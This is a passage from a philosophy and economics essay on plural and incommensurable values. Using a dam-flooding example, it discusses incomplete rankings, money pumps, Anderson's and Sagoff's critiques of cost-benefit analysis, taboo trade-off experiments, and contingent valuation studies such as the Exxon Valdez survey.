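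To keep the gaps, one can use a whole set of functions $\mathcal{U}$ and require them to agree:

$$x \succsim y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u(x) \geq u(y) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } \mathcal{U}.$$

$x \succsim y$ means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of this for lotteries, with expected values in place of $u(x)$ and $u(y)$, under conditions similar to von Neumann and Morgenstern's but without completeness. The official's functions are the weighted totals for weights from 0.3 to 0.7. Each total changes linearly with the weight, so a design that scores higher than another at both 0.3 and 0.7 also scores higher at every weight between them, and the official needs to check only those two columns of the table.

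Evren and Ok (2011) considered rankings without lotteries. If a ranking is transitive and places each option at least as high as itself, it can be represented by a set of functions such that $x$ is at least as good as $y$ exactly when no function scores $x$ lower than $y$. To prove this, for each option $z$, let $u_z(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is at least as good as $z$, and 0 if not. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$, transitivity ensures that $x$ scores 1 wherever $y$ does. Conversely, if $x$ never scores lower than $y$, then $u_y(x)$ is 1 because $u_y(y)$ is 1, so $x$ is at least as good as $y$. It is harder to determine when the functions can be continuous, which their paper also addresses. The basic result covers even lexical rankings, but it only restates a ranking that someone already has.

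With lotteries, the set does more than reproduce the ranking of outcomes, as a puzzle adapted from Caspar Hare shows. In the dam example, B+ is B with its wood score raised to 5.2, and the ground is equally likely to be rock or clay. The first contractor will build A+ on rock and B+ on clay, while the second will build B on rock and A on clay. The first contractor's design is not better than the second's on either kind of ground. Yet the first contractor's expected total is 0.1 higher at every weight, so an official who uses the set must hire that contractor. Hare agrees with this choice, which he calls taking the sugar, but philosophers remain divided. An official who only compares the designs separately on rock and on clay could hire either contractor.

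### Choosing without a complete ranking

If the official may choose only an option that is at least as good as every other, a choice between A+ and B leaves no permissible option. Sen recommends a weaker rule, which permits any option unless another is better, so the official may choose either design.

The rule is sometimes too permissive. When all four designs are available, it rejects A, which A+ beats, but allows C. No single design beats C at every weight, since C narrowly beats A+ at a weight of 0.3 and B at 0.7. But C is not the best design at any admissible weight, because B is best at low weights and A+ at high ones. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed permitting only options that are best on at least one admissible way of weighing, which would exclude C. That seems right for the official, who can't give any admissible reason for building C.

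Repeated choices raise a second worry. Suppose the official has approved A+ and a contractor offers to replace it with B. Neither is better than the other, so the official may accept. The contractor then offers to replace B with A, and the official may accept for the same reason. The official now has A, which is worse than A+ at every weight, and should be willing to pay a small fee to get A+ back. The contractor could repeat this until the official ran out of money. Economists call such a scheme a money pump, and some take it to show that rational preferences must be complete.

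The scheme works less well here than against someone with circular preferences, who strictly prefers each new offer. This official may accept the swaps but has no reason to, and could refuse. Broome adds that someone who chooses B over A+ has also in effect rejected A, which is worse than A+. To take A later, she would have to repudiate her earlier choice. She can do that, but she can't endorse both decisions at once. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, people can commit themselves to one and so create a reason to stick with it.

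All these replies let the past affect the present choice. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the principle that what it is rational to choose depends only on what one can still bring about. On that principle, having once had A+ makes no difference to whether the official can rationally exchange B for A. But it is not foolish to remember a rejected design, since doing so prevents the loss. The official can also avoid the loss by settling on a weight below 0.484 when choosing B and using it from then on, so that A loses to B in the next round. The official's later choices would look like those of someone who maximises a single function, but the official would have decided on the weight, and another official could reasonably have decided on 0.6.

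### Regret

Some pluralists argue from the regret people feel after choosing. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Bernard Williams argued that when two obligations conflict and a person acts on the stronger one, the other remains, and she can reasonably regret not having met it. Michael Stocker, in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990), connected regret with plural goods. Someone who takes £10 instead of £5 has no reason to miss the £5, but an official who rightly builds a dam that destroys a wood may still mourn the wood. Stocker would explain this by saying that the electricity lacks something the wood had.

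The money example makes this persuasive, but money is unusual because any pound can replace another. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. The same value is at stake on both sides, and the options may be equally bad. Nobody would tell her that saving a child of equal worth leaves her nothing to regret. A monist can say that she grieves for the particular child she lost, and that saving the other doesn't bring that child back. Likewise, a hedonist official could regret the descendants' grief even if the townspeople gained more pleasure, because the pleasure went to other people.

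Griffin calls this feature irreplaceability and warns against mistaking it for incommensurability. It can occur even when the ranking is clear. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream may correctly choose two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. So regret is weak evidence that goods are plural, and even weaker evidence that some of them can't be ranked against each other.

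It does show that a correct ranking can leave out something the official needs to know. From the totals, 4.4 against 3.2, she can tell that she should build B instead of A, but not that the town will have less power or that she may owe the townspeople an explanation. She has to keep the separate scores to see those things.

### Rewriting moral theories as maximisation

A defender of single functions could reply that every moral theory maximises something. Suppose a woman believes she must not break a promise even to prevent five other people from breaking theirs. She allows more broken promises than necessary, but she can still be described as doing what is best if outcomes are ranked from her point of view, so that her breaking a promise is worse than five other people breaking theirs. Philosophers call this consequentialising, and James Dreier and Douglas Portmore are among its defenders.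 Portmore finds it attractive because it preserves both common moral judgements and the idea that it can't be wrong to do what is best.

Almost any theory can be trivially restated as an instruction to maximise a function. One assigns 1 to each act the theory permits in the circumstances and 0 to each act it forbids, then tells people to maximise. As with Evren and Ok's two-valued functions, one needs the verdicts before one can write the function down. The official can't learn from it whether to flood the valley, because the number assigned to flooding depends on the answer. The method also resembles the treatment of Sen's polite guest, whose choices become consistent once somebody redescribes the last apple as a different option. It fails for a theory with real dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong, because at least one act in any finite list has the highest score and maximising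 would permit it.

A function is more informative if it has few terms and somebody has fixed them in advance. If the official's decisions about three valleys determined the weight, the weighted total would imply something about a fourth, and she might disagree with it. Portmore's version is also more than a list of verdicts, because it ties what people should do to what they have reason to prefer. But in his version the ranking differs from person to person. The woman ranks her own broken promise below five broken by strangers, and each of the strangers ranks the outcomes differently. These rankings no longer represent the goodness $G(x)$ that welfarists and their critics were arguing about, which is the same from everyone's point of view. An official choosing for all 10,200 people would still have to decide whose ranking to maximise.

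## Whether different goods call for different ways of valuing

In every function discussed so far, each good contributes an amount, and the official aims to maximise the total. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that this is a mistake whatever weights the official chooses. On her view, electricity, an ancient wood and a grandmother's grave not only matter to different degrees but also call for different ways of valuing, and wanting more of a thing is only one way to value it.

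### Attitudes and their objects

For Anderson, to value something for its own sake is to have a complex of favourable attitudes towards it, which affects what one notices, feels, considers and does. *Making Sense of Value*, Piper's (1996) critical discussion of the book, gives the example of parents who love their children. They are proud when the children do well, alarmed when they are in danger, and ready to rescue them. A father who felt the pride but only mild regret at the danger would not love his children. Respect, admiration and awe each have their own pattern of responses. Use is a much simpler attitude, in which a person treats a thing as a means to her own ends and replaces it when something else would serve as well.

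Anderson holds that a thing is valuable in a particular way if it makes sense for someone to value it in that way. In one of her examples, a woman cherishes an ugly bracelet because a friend gave it to her. If the two become enemies, it makes sense for her to stop cherishing it, although the bracelet itself hasn't changed.

Anderson also reverses the order in which welfarists and many of their critics explain value. They start by asking which states of the world are better, whereas she thinks that most states of affairs are worth caring about only because the people, animals, communities and things in them are. Suppose a woman weeds her grandmother's grave every spring for her grandmother's sake. If she only wanted the grave free of weeds, she should be glad to hire a contractor who would clear it for less than it costs her to travel there.

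Anderson's objection to cost-benefit analysis follows from this. An analyst can sensibly ask what the townswoman would pay for an electric heater, which she can use as she likes without giving anyone a reason for wanting it. If he asks the descendants the same question about the graves, he treats the graves as another object of private use. But the descendants honour the dead by visiting the graves, keeping diggers away, and moving the bones only if there is no alternative, and then with a ceremony. An analyst who records only a sum of money leaves all of this out. Better measurement would not answer the objection, because £50,000 could be exactly the sum at which a descendant would give in and still misrepresent how she values the graves.

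### Why another term may not be enough

The defender of the wood wanted the official to add a term, $kA$, for woodland. The official could also add a term for the number of undisturbed graves. But suppose that flooding the 60 graves in this valley would spare 70 graves in the next one. An official who wants as many undisturbed graves as possible has a reason to flood the 60. The descendant would not accept that honouring her grandmother gives anyone a reason to flood the grave.

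Anderson also cares how the official treats the graves. One official might consult the descendants and move the remains with a ceremony, while another secretly sends in excavators at night. Even if everyone's welfare and the number of graves lost were the same, the second official would have treated the dead and their families with contempt. Simply adding more kinds of goods to the sum does not yet account for this difference.

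The obvious reply is to include a term for respectful treatment in the objective, since attitudes and the ways people act on them are also facts about the world. This works for the two officials but does less well with the 60 graves, because an official who maximises respectful treatment should treat one family with contempt if that prevents two other officials from doing the same. Ranking outcomes from each official's own point of view, as Portmore does, would avoid this result, but there would no longer be a single ranking for everyone.

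### Consumers and citizens

Mark Sagoff's *The Economy of the Earth* (revised edition 2007, first published 1988) takes a different approach to cost-benefit analysis. Sagoff distinguishes what a person wants for herself as a consumer from what she judges right for the community as a citizen.

Sagoff's best-known example is the Mineral King Valley in California, which the US Forest Service had decided to lease to Walt Disney Enterprises for a ski resort. In the chapter *The Allocation and Distribution of Resources* (2007), he describes asking students in his environmental ethics course about the plan. The resort would be a $35 million complex with room for 14,000 visitors a day and a new 20-mile highway, part of it through Sequoia National Park. About six students had visited the valley or thought they would visit it undeveloped. The others complained of mosquitoes and the lack of films. Keat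 (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, reports that many were enthusiastic about visiting the resort, but when Sagoff asked whether it should go ahead, almost all opposed it and thought the plan loathsome.

An analyst who looked only at where the students would spend their money would have recorded a gain from the resort and almost no loss. Their objection would also have been hard to raise in court. According to the National Park Service's *Challenge of the Big Trees*, the Supreme Court rejected the Sierra Club's suit against the resort in 1972 because the club had not shown that it was suffering direct harm. The students could not have shown any harm to themselves either, since they did not mean to spend their holidays in the place they were defending.

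Economists can try to include such objections by asking people what they would pay to keep the valley as it is. Sagoff thinks this is a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating something as a kind of thing it isn't. When the students say the resort would be wrong, they are making a claim that could be true or false and that they can be asked to defend. Sagoff compares pricing this claim to settling a trial by measuring how strongly the jurors would prefer each verdict before they have heard the evidence.

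The mistake changes the analyst's total. If a resident has a good argument that we owe it to the dead to leave their graves undisturbed, the argument doesn't get better when 3,000 neighbours accept it. But if each of them would pay £100 to act on it, the total rises by £300,000. A defender of cost-benefit analysis could fairly say that the total measures how much people would sacrifice for their belief, and that a democratic official ought to know this. But it doesn't help the official decide whether the belief is true.

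Keat accepts the charge but thinks Sagoff conflates two mistakes. The first is to treat a moral judgement, such as that polluting a river is a desecration, as a preference. The second concerns someone who values the river for what its beauty adds to her own life, but refuses to name a price because she thinks nothing she could buy is comparable. The analyst is right to treat her answer as being about her own welfare, but wrong to assume that money can measure it.

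Keat also doubts that the students were torn between being consumers and being citizens. Many Americans believe that a good society gives everyone plenty to enjoy, so citizens have public reasons both to favour the resort and to oppose it. Sagoff asked the students whether they would go themselves. If he had asked them instead to consider everyone who would enjoy skiing there, the conflict would have been between two things they valued as citizens. Similarly, a townsman who votes for the dam may be thinking of his neighbours' heating bills, not his own.

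Keat says citizens might even debate the matter and agree to use cost-benefit analysis. He thinks this would be a poor decision, but it would be a political judgement in favour of consumption, and nobody would have confused the two roles. So Sagoff's distinction shows that an official can't infer the students' judgement about the resort from the fact that they would buy lift passes, but it doesn't show that citizens must protect the valley or reject cost-benefit analysis.

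### Refusing to price a friendship

Joseph Raz offered a deeper explanation of why people refuse to name a price, which doesn't depend on the small-improvement argument. Suppose a stranger offers a woman £20,000 never to speak to her closest friend again, and she refuses without working out whether the friendship is worth more. On Raz's view, refusing to compare friendship with money, or to exchange one for the other, is part of being a friend. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability. Haggling would show that she was not the friend she had seemed to be, even if she and the stranger never agreed on a sum.

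People do give up friendships for money in a looser sense. The same woman might take a better-paid job in Australia, knowing that she and her friend will lose touch. This doesn't refute Raz, because she hasn't sold the friendship. She takes the job for her career and accepts the loss as a consequence. But her choice suggests that she can weigh the friendship against her career when she has to.

Ruth Chang objects that a friend might refuse the stranger's offer because friendship is worth far more than money, which is itself a comparison. If the two could not be compared, it would also be hard to explain what was wrong with taking the £20,000. Raz can answer that a woman who took it would have shown herself unfit for friendship, without necessarily having made a mistake about value. This is a plausible account of what friends owe each other, but it doesn't follow that nobody else may compare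 friendship with money. An official deciding whether to spend £20,000 on a bus route that lets elderly people see their friends doesn't betray a friend of her own by making the comparison.

### Experiments on taboo trade-offs

Whether other people allow officials to make such comparisons is partly an empirical question. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied "taboo trade-offs", in which someone weighs a "sacred" value, such as a life, against an ordinary one, such as money. Drawing on Raz's idea, they predicted that people would be outraged by anyone who even considered such a trade.

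Their first experiment involved 127 students from campus political groups. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food and a doctor's services, and nine deals involving things like votes, human organs, and adoption rights for orphans. On a seven-point scale, average outrage was 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the other deals. The libertarians, only 12 of the students, were hardly bothered by either.

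Tetlock and colleagues also asked the students to volunteer to help oppose an invented proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Mainstream liberals and conservatives were more willing to volunteer if they had already judged the list of deals (average scores of 5.68 and 5.46) than if the request came first (4.35 and 4.48). Tetlock and colleagues suggest that merely thinking about the deals made students feel tainted and want to reaffirm their values. They acknowledge that the list might instead have made the political threat seem more serious.

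In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on other hospital needs. In the other version, which Tetlock and colleagues call a tragic trade-off, one liver was available for two equally sick boys. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. The table shows participants' average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

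| What Robert did | Easy, quick decision | Difficult, slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Spent the $1 million on other hospital needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Spent the $1 million on saving Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Gave the only liver to Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Gave the only liver to the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought better of Robert for taking his time when he had to choose between two boys, but worse of him for taking his time when he had to choose between a boy and money, even if he saved the boy. We would expect this if people thought that making the comparison was itself a kind of betrayal. But they may also have taken the long delay as evidence that Robert had nearly let Johnny die and might do so next time. Someone who cared only about saving lives could draw that conclusion too.

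The taboo version also conceals that Robert could spend the $1 million on better equipment and on recruiting talented doctors, which would presumably save other patients. Described that way, his choice is much closer to the tragic one. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic, so their outrage depends partly on the description.

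Other results suggest that the refusals are more than confusion about an odd question. *What's bad is easy* tested 22 potentially taboo scenarios and found that people expressed their disapproval consistently across several ways of asking for their preferences. In *Tetlock and Taboo*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes surveys in which 90 per cent of people opposed markets in organs and adoption rights. When Tetlock asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, everybody had a high guaranteed income, and every other method had failed, opposition fell to 60 per cent. So about a third of the opponents objected to consequences that policy might prevent, while most objected to something else or could not say what they objected to. Caplan thinks the taboo is silly. The surveys can't settle whether he is right, since people may persist in an objection that isn't justified.

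### Budgets and the meaning of money

Economists have a good reply to anyone who refuses to put a price on life: public budgets do it anyway. Suppose a region's health department spends £5 million on a treatment that will save one life, while its roads department turns down crash barriers that would save one life for every £1 million. Spending the £5 million on barriers instead would save five people rather than one, so four more people die because officials didn't compare the two, however those officials feel about pricing life.

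Anderson could reply that the budgets show what the departments did, not what they think a life is worth. That is true, but it doesn't help the four. A better answer is that the region can compare lives with lives, as Robert did with the two boys, and choose the barriers without putting a price on anybody. This works until the region has to divide its money between safety and schools. It then gives up some chance of saving lives for something else, and any budget implies a rate of exchange. Officials who respect everyone equally have good reason to find out the rate, if only to avoid protecting some people much less than others.

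The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski question whether naming a price is disrespectful. They argue that the meaning of money is a convention that varies between cultures. Cash is the proper wedding present in some places but a careless one in others. In the early nineteenth century, many Americans thought life insurance put a price on death, but a father who buys it today is seen as looking after his family. If a taboo on sales prevents something valuable, such as more kidneys for transplant, they think we should consider changing the convention instead of forbidding the sale.

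This is persuasive about symbols. A widow can accept damages for her husband's death without anyone thinking she has sold him, so money doesn't always represent a price. But the descendants live under today's conventions, and an official who offers them cash can't excuse the insult by saying that people elsewhere would be flattered. Anderson's objection also concerns the rights that come with ownership, since a person who buys a thing for private use may normally do as she likes with it. Even if everyone in the valley came to regard cash as a mark of deep respect, the new owner of the burial ground would still be free to dig it up.

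### What makes an attitude fit

Anderson's theory requires that some attitudes fit their objects and others don't. If a townsman looks at the ancient wood and sees only timber, she must be able to explain what he is missing. Piper points out that her test, whether an attitude "makes sense", can mean two things. It may mean that other people can understand why somebody has the attitude. This is too weak, since everyone can understand why a spiteful neighbour would enjoy seeing the graves flooded. Or it may mean that there is good reason to have the attitude, in which case Anderson has to say where the reasons come from. She can't just say that the wood is valuable, because she has explained value in terms of the attitudes that make sense.

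She answers that an attitude makes sense if people would endorse it from a common point of view, which they reach by exchanging reasons under certain rules. Among other things, they must give everyone equal authority to criticise, exclude nobody competent to take part, and apply reasons consistently to themselves and others.

Piper's counterexample is a man who has been an outsider in all three communities he has lived in. He values solitude and silence because of experiences that nobody else has had. Other people might never accept his reasons, but he can explain his values, act on them consistently and understand himself. Piper thinks this is enough to make his values rational. She allows that they may still be morally unacceptable. This concession is important because a consistent bigot could also trace his values to his experiences.

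Anderson's rules are meant to do better here. But *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1995), a review in *Hypatia* of her book of the same name, argues that they can't rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies. Requiring agreement therefore risks dismissing an eccentric who is right, without guaranteeing that the group will reject a prejudice its members share.

Piper raises a related objection to Anderson's claim that people can value something in a particular way only where there are shared norms for expressing it. Piper thinks this leaves out anybody who is awkward or lost for words, such as a man in a television advertisement who takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and gives her a clown-shaped pin where she expects a ring, though he may love her very much. Anderson herself says that when a society has no adequate way to express attitudes its members endorse on reflection, they should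 invent one. Piper replies that the attitudes must then have existed before the norms did. A descendant who can't explain what she feels at the graveside may still be right to feel it, and if so, it can't be her neighbours' agreement that makes her right.

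## What happens when people are asked to price goods without a market

Anderson and Sagoff object to asking people what they would pay to keep a valley or a grave. Economists have asked the public such questions for decades, and the answers provide some evidence about whether the objection is right.

Economists began asking people to price goods without a market partly because conservationists otherwise had to rely on weak economic arguments. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold recalled that when songbirds seemed to be disappearing, ornithologists defended them with shaky evidence that insects would eat us up without birds to control them. He wrote that the evidence "had to be economic in order to be valid" (quoted in Banzhaf, 2017). In 1967 the economist John Krutilla proposed a broader idea of what is economic. Resources for the Future's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017)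 describes his reasons for valuing the environment, including that people may simply enjoy the existence of a unique landscape. If a woman would pay £20 to keep a canyon she will never visit, she loses something when engineers flood it, and on Krutilla's view her loss should be counted as an economic one.

Economists call this existence value. It is the largest part of passive-use value, the value people place on things they don't use. Despite its name, existence value is not what the defender of the wood has in mind, because it would fall to zero if everyone stopped caring about the wood. It is still relevant to her case, since some people would pay to keep the wood because they think it is good in itself.

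### How the Exxon Valdez survey worked

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Economists could estimate the fishermen's losses from catches and prices. But most Americans had never been to the Sound, and those who cared about it anyway had made no purchases that economists could use to estimate its value to them. The state of Alaska therefore paid for a contingent valuation survey, in which researchers describe a good that has no market and ask people whether they would pay for it. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe its design in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*.

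Carson and colleagues interviewed 1,043 people at home, from a random sample of American households, with a response rate of 75.2 per cent. Interviewers said that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no bird species with extinction, and that the populations should recover within three to five years. They then described a programme in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years. Each household would pay a one-time federal tax. The researchers tested this means of payment, which economists call the payment vehicle, in pilot surveys because people who find it implausible don't take the choice seriously.

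The interviewer asked how the respondent would vote if the programme cost the household a stated amount, which varied between groups. At $10, 67 per cent voted for the programme, and at $120, 34 per cent did. People who voted yes were then asked about a higher amount, and everyone else about a lower one. These answers give only a range for each household, but they allow a cautious estimate of the mean if we assume that every household would pay only the lowest amount in its range.

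| Most the household would pay | Share of households | Lowest amount × share |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $5 | 28.6% | $0.00 |
| $5 to $10 | 2.9% | $0.15 |
| $10 to $30 | 15.0% | $1.50 |
| $30 to $60 | 15.7% | $4.71 |
| $60 to $120 | 15.7% | $9.42 |
| $120 to $250 | 13.2% | $15.84 |
| Over $250 | 8.8% | $22.00 |

The last column adds up to about $53.60, and about two-fifths of that comes from the 9 per cent of households in the bottom row. The median is much less sensitive to those households. Carson and colleagues estimated it at about $30 by fitting a smooth curve to the answers, then multiplied it by roughly 91 million English-speaking households to get their published figure of $2.8 billion. The cautious mean of $53.60 gives $4.87 billion, and the mean from a better-fitting curve gives $7.19 billion.

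So the same interviews support totals that differ by more than a factor of two. The median is the tax at which a referendum would be tied, whereas an analyst who wants to add up everyone's willingness to pay needs the mean. Carson and colleagues chose the median because they wanted a lower bound that would hold up in court. Exxon settled, paying $1 billion for damage to natural resources on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration.

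### What Arrow and Solow's panel required

Exxon sponsored a conference volume that criticised the method. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a federal agency that had to write rules for assessing oil-spill damage, then asked six experts whether such surveys could be reliable. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow chaired the panel. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, recommended that researchers should:

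- draw a random sample and interview people in person, or at least by telephone;
- ask for a yes-or-no vote on a tax, not for a sum;
- ask what people would pay, not what they would accept;
- remind them of similar places that the spill did not damage, and of other things they could buy;
- let them decline to vote, and ask everyone for their reasons;
- choose the more conservative design when in doubt.

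The panel put the burden of proof on the researchers. It would reject a survey if, among other faults, people's answers did not vary enough with the size of the damage. It considered surveys that met its conditions "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process", in which judges and juries would also hear other evidence.

The panel also expected people to overstate what they would pay. In an experiment in Montana, one group said whether they would give money to maintain the flow of two rivers where rare fish spawn, and a similar group could give it on the spot. More people offered hypothetical money than real money, but contributors in both groups offered similar amounts. People even overstated how many strawberries they would buy, by up to 50 per cent. Another worry was that a household that would pay $50 to prevent one spill might say the same about the next, and about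 every polluted river, until it had promised more than its income.

### 2,000 birds or 200,000

The best-known evidence against the method comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), a study that Exxon paid for. In it, 1,205 people in two shopping malls near Atlanta read about migratory birds that die when they land in ponds of waste oil, and wrote down what they would pay for covers on the ponds. The covers would save 2,000 birds a year in one version of the questionnaire, 20,000 in another and 200,000 in a third. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That is 4 cents per bird in the smallest version and less than a twentieth of a cent in the largest.

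Defenders pointed out that the questionnaires described 2,000 birds as much less than 1 per cent of the population and 200,000 as about 2 per cent, so people may have thought both losses were tiny. This may explain part of the result, but studies of other goods had similar findings. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) list several in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one. In Britain, people would pay 29 per cent more for a road-safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries.

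Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had found a related pattern, which they called embedding. They asked some people what they would pay for better disaster preparedness and others what they would pay for better rescue equipment and personnel, which is only one part of preparedness. The two groups named about the same amount, according to Jonathan Baron, who is quoted in a comment on Overcoming Bias' *Scope Insensitivity*. People also value a good less when they set its value by dividing up a larger sum. In one study that Kahneman and colleagues cite, people would pay $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when they considered it alone. When they first named a sum for environmental protection in general and then divided it up, they allotted 29 cents to the coast.

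### Diamond and Hausman against Hanemann and Carson

In 1994 the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman (not the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends preferences as evidence) argued that the prices people give do not measure preferences for the good. Respondents may be enjoying the thought of helping, which economists call a warm glow, or expressing anger at oil companies. Diamond and Hausman thought no number was better than one of this kind, and that government should rely on experts instead.

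Michael Hanemann, who had worked on the Alaskan survey, replied that good surveys do respond to the size of the damage, and that economists should not reject a preference because of its motive. His point about motives is fair, but it doesn't successfully defend the bird study. If people are buying a warm glow, the sum they offer measures what that feeling is worth to them, not what Exxon owes them for the dead birds.

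The Alaskan survey did better on this test, though only indirectly. Respondents who privately expected the next spill to do more damage would pay more to prevent it. Carson and Robert Mitchell also reported a study in which people would pay $3.78 to remove a small risk from drinking water and $15.23 to remove one 600 times larger. Carson counts this as sensitivity to scope, but Kahneman and colleagues think a fourfold increase is far too small.

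After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the US government commissioned a survey designed to meet the earlier criticisms. Bishop and 19 co-authors (2017) reported the results in *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets*. Respondents who read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation would pay an average of $136 to prevent a similar spill. Those who also read about harm to dolphins, corals, young fish and young turtles would pay $153. The researchers multiplied the $153 by about 113 million households to estimate a total of $17.2 billion.

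The average therefore rose with the damage, but it is hard to say whether it rose enough. If people's preferences are consistent, those who already had the smaller programme should be willing to pay about $17 more to prevent the additional harm, but nobody asked them. In 2015, William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train ran this kind of check by repeating a survey about river and lake quality in which stated values had risen with scope. They found that people's values for the parts added up to about three times their value for the whole. Even when values rise with scope, then, the total can depend heavily on how researchers divide up the good. Jerry Hausman had by then called the method "hopeless", while Carson maintained that it was a practical alternative where there are no prices.

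### People who refuse to answer

About 18 per cent of the Alaskan respondents volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay the whole cost. Economists call such replies protest answers. These respondents would pay much less than similar people who did not protest, but their low answers don't mean that they cared little about the Sound. When Carson and colleagues adjusted for the protests, the median amount people would pay rose from $30 to $37.

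An analyst can drop protesters, count their answers as zero or estimate what they would have paid if they had not protested. Arrow and colleagues noted that if enough protesters are dropped, the survey no longer represents the public. All three methods treat the protest as an obstacle to measurement, although "the company that spilled the oil should pay for it" is a good answer to the question of who should pay.

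Refusals are more common when researchers ask people how much they would accept for a loss. Because the public owned the resources in the Sound, the legally correct measure was the least that people would accept for losing them. Respondents find such questions implausible, partly because they don't believe they have a personal right to sell a public good, so Carson and colleagues avoided asking them. Their reason is close to Sagoff's point about citizens, though they were trying to make the survey work.

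Arrow and colleagues wrote that willingness to accept should exceed willingness to pay, "if only trivially", but the gap is usually larger than that. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that willingness to accept was on average about seven times willingness to pay, with larger ratios for goods that people don't ordinarily buy. In 2014 Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt reviewed 76 studies and found an average ratio of a little over three, using an average that gives less weight to extreme cases. The descendants' ratio of 25 is well above both. Hypothetical questions don't fully explain the gap. As Knetsch reports, most people keep whichever of a coffee mug and a chocolate bar they are given first, and the gap persists when people trade repeatedly for real money.

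### Three explanations

The results could come from a faulty survey, in which case people have definite values that a better survey would find. People could instead be forming a preference as they answer, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Or they could be expressing a judgement that is not an amount of money, and converting it because the researcher requires an answer in dollars.

Some errors do come from the survey method. People offer less when the money is real, and their answers depend heavily on the format of the question. In a second experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, 34 per cent of people said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000 to reduce harm from oil spills, but only 3 per cent gave a figure that high when asked to name their own. Better survey design can presumably reduce such errors.

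Better design is less likely to remove embedding. Bishop (2018), who led the Deepwater survey and defends the method, points out that embedding also occurs with ordinary private goods and real transactions. This counts against explaining it by hypothetical questions alone or by the warm glow, since few people feel virtuous about buying something for themselves. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments whose results were generally inconsistent with the warm glow and with two related explanations, that people think of payment as a contribution and that they have a fixed budget for good causes.

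These findings fit the idea that people build preferences as they answer. That idea is also compatible with a national survey that used the final Alaskan questionnaire and gave almost identical estimates two years later. People who build a preference from a questionnaire should build much the same one whenever they go through the same photographs, maps and arguments in the same order. The similar estimates therefore show that the procedure is reliable, but not that the values existed before the interview.

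Kahneman and colleagues argue that people start with an attitude, a feeling for or against something, and use dollars to express how strong it is. For an earlier study, *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1994), Kahneman and Ritov asked visitors to a San Francisco museum about 37 public problems. Some said what they would pay, and others rated importance, political support or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The problems ranked very similarly by money and by ratings, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.84. This is limited evidence for the attitude account, since people with ordinary preferences would also pay more for what they think important.

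In another experiment, 899 adults considered cases in which a company had injured someone. Some rated how outrageous the company's conduct was, and others set punitive damages in dollars, as a jury would. The two groups' rankings again agreed closely, although jurors who set damages aren't buying anything. So people can rank cases sensibly in dollars without having a price in mind.

Even so, the Alaskan votes reflected cost and income as well as attitude. Support fell as the tax rose, richer people would pay more, and only 3 of the 1,043 respondents agreed to more than 2 per cent of their income. Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994), in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, found that a psychological model of moral norms explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. People seem to think more about cost when they vote on a tax than when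 they are asked for a contribution.

Kahneman and colleagues report that people respond to quantity when it varies from one question to the next. This suggests that those who saw only one number had overlooked it, perhaps because they were picturing a single oil-soaked bird. The finding counts against a reply Sagoff might still make, that people were making a judgement to which numbers are irrelevant. A person who thinks it wrong to let birds drown in oil need not think it a hundred times more wrong when there are a hundred times as many birds. But if that explained the results, showing people several quantities side by side should make no difference to their answers.

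People asked to price goods without a market don't respond as a consistent buyer would. When researchers varied both the species and the size of its decline, a larger decline raised contributions by about the same amount for a popular species as for an obscure one. Someone who valued each animal should have increased their contribution more for the popular species.

I think the second explanation accounts for most of this evidence, and that people usually start from an attitude and respond to cost, though only to a limited extent. The protest answers are different because a person who says that Exxon should pay has given a reason, which other people can accept or dispute. An attitude in Kahneman's sense may be only a reaction to a picture, so evidence that people express attitudes in dollars does not show that they have made the kind of judgement Sagoff was defending.

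### Measures other than money

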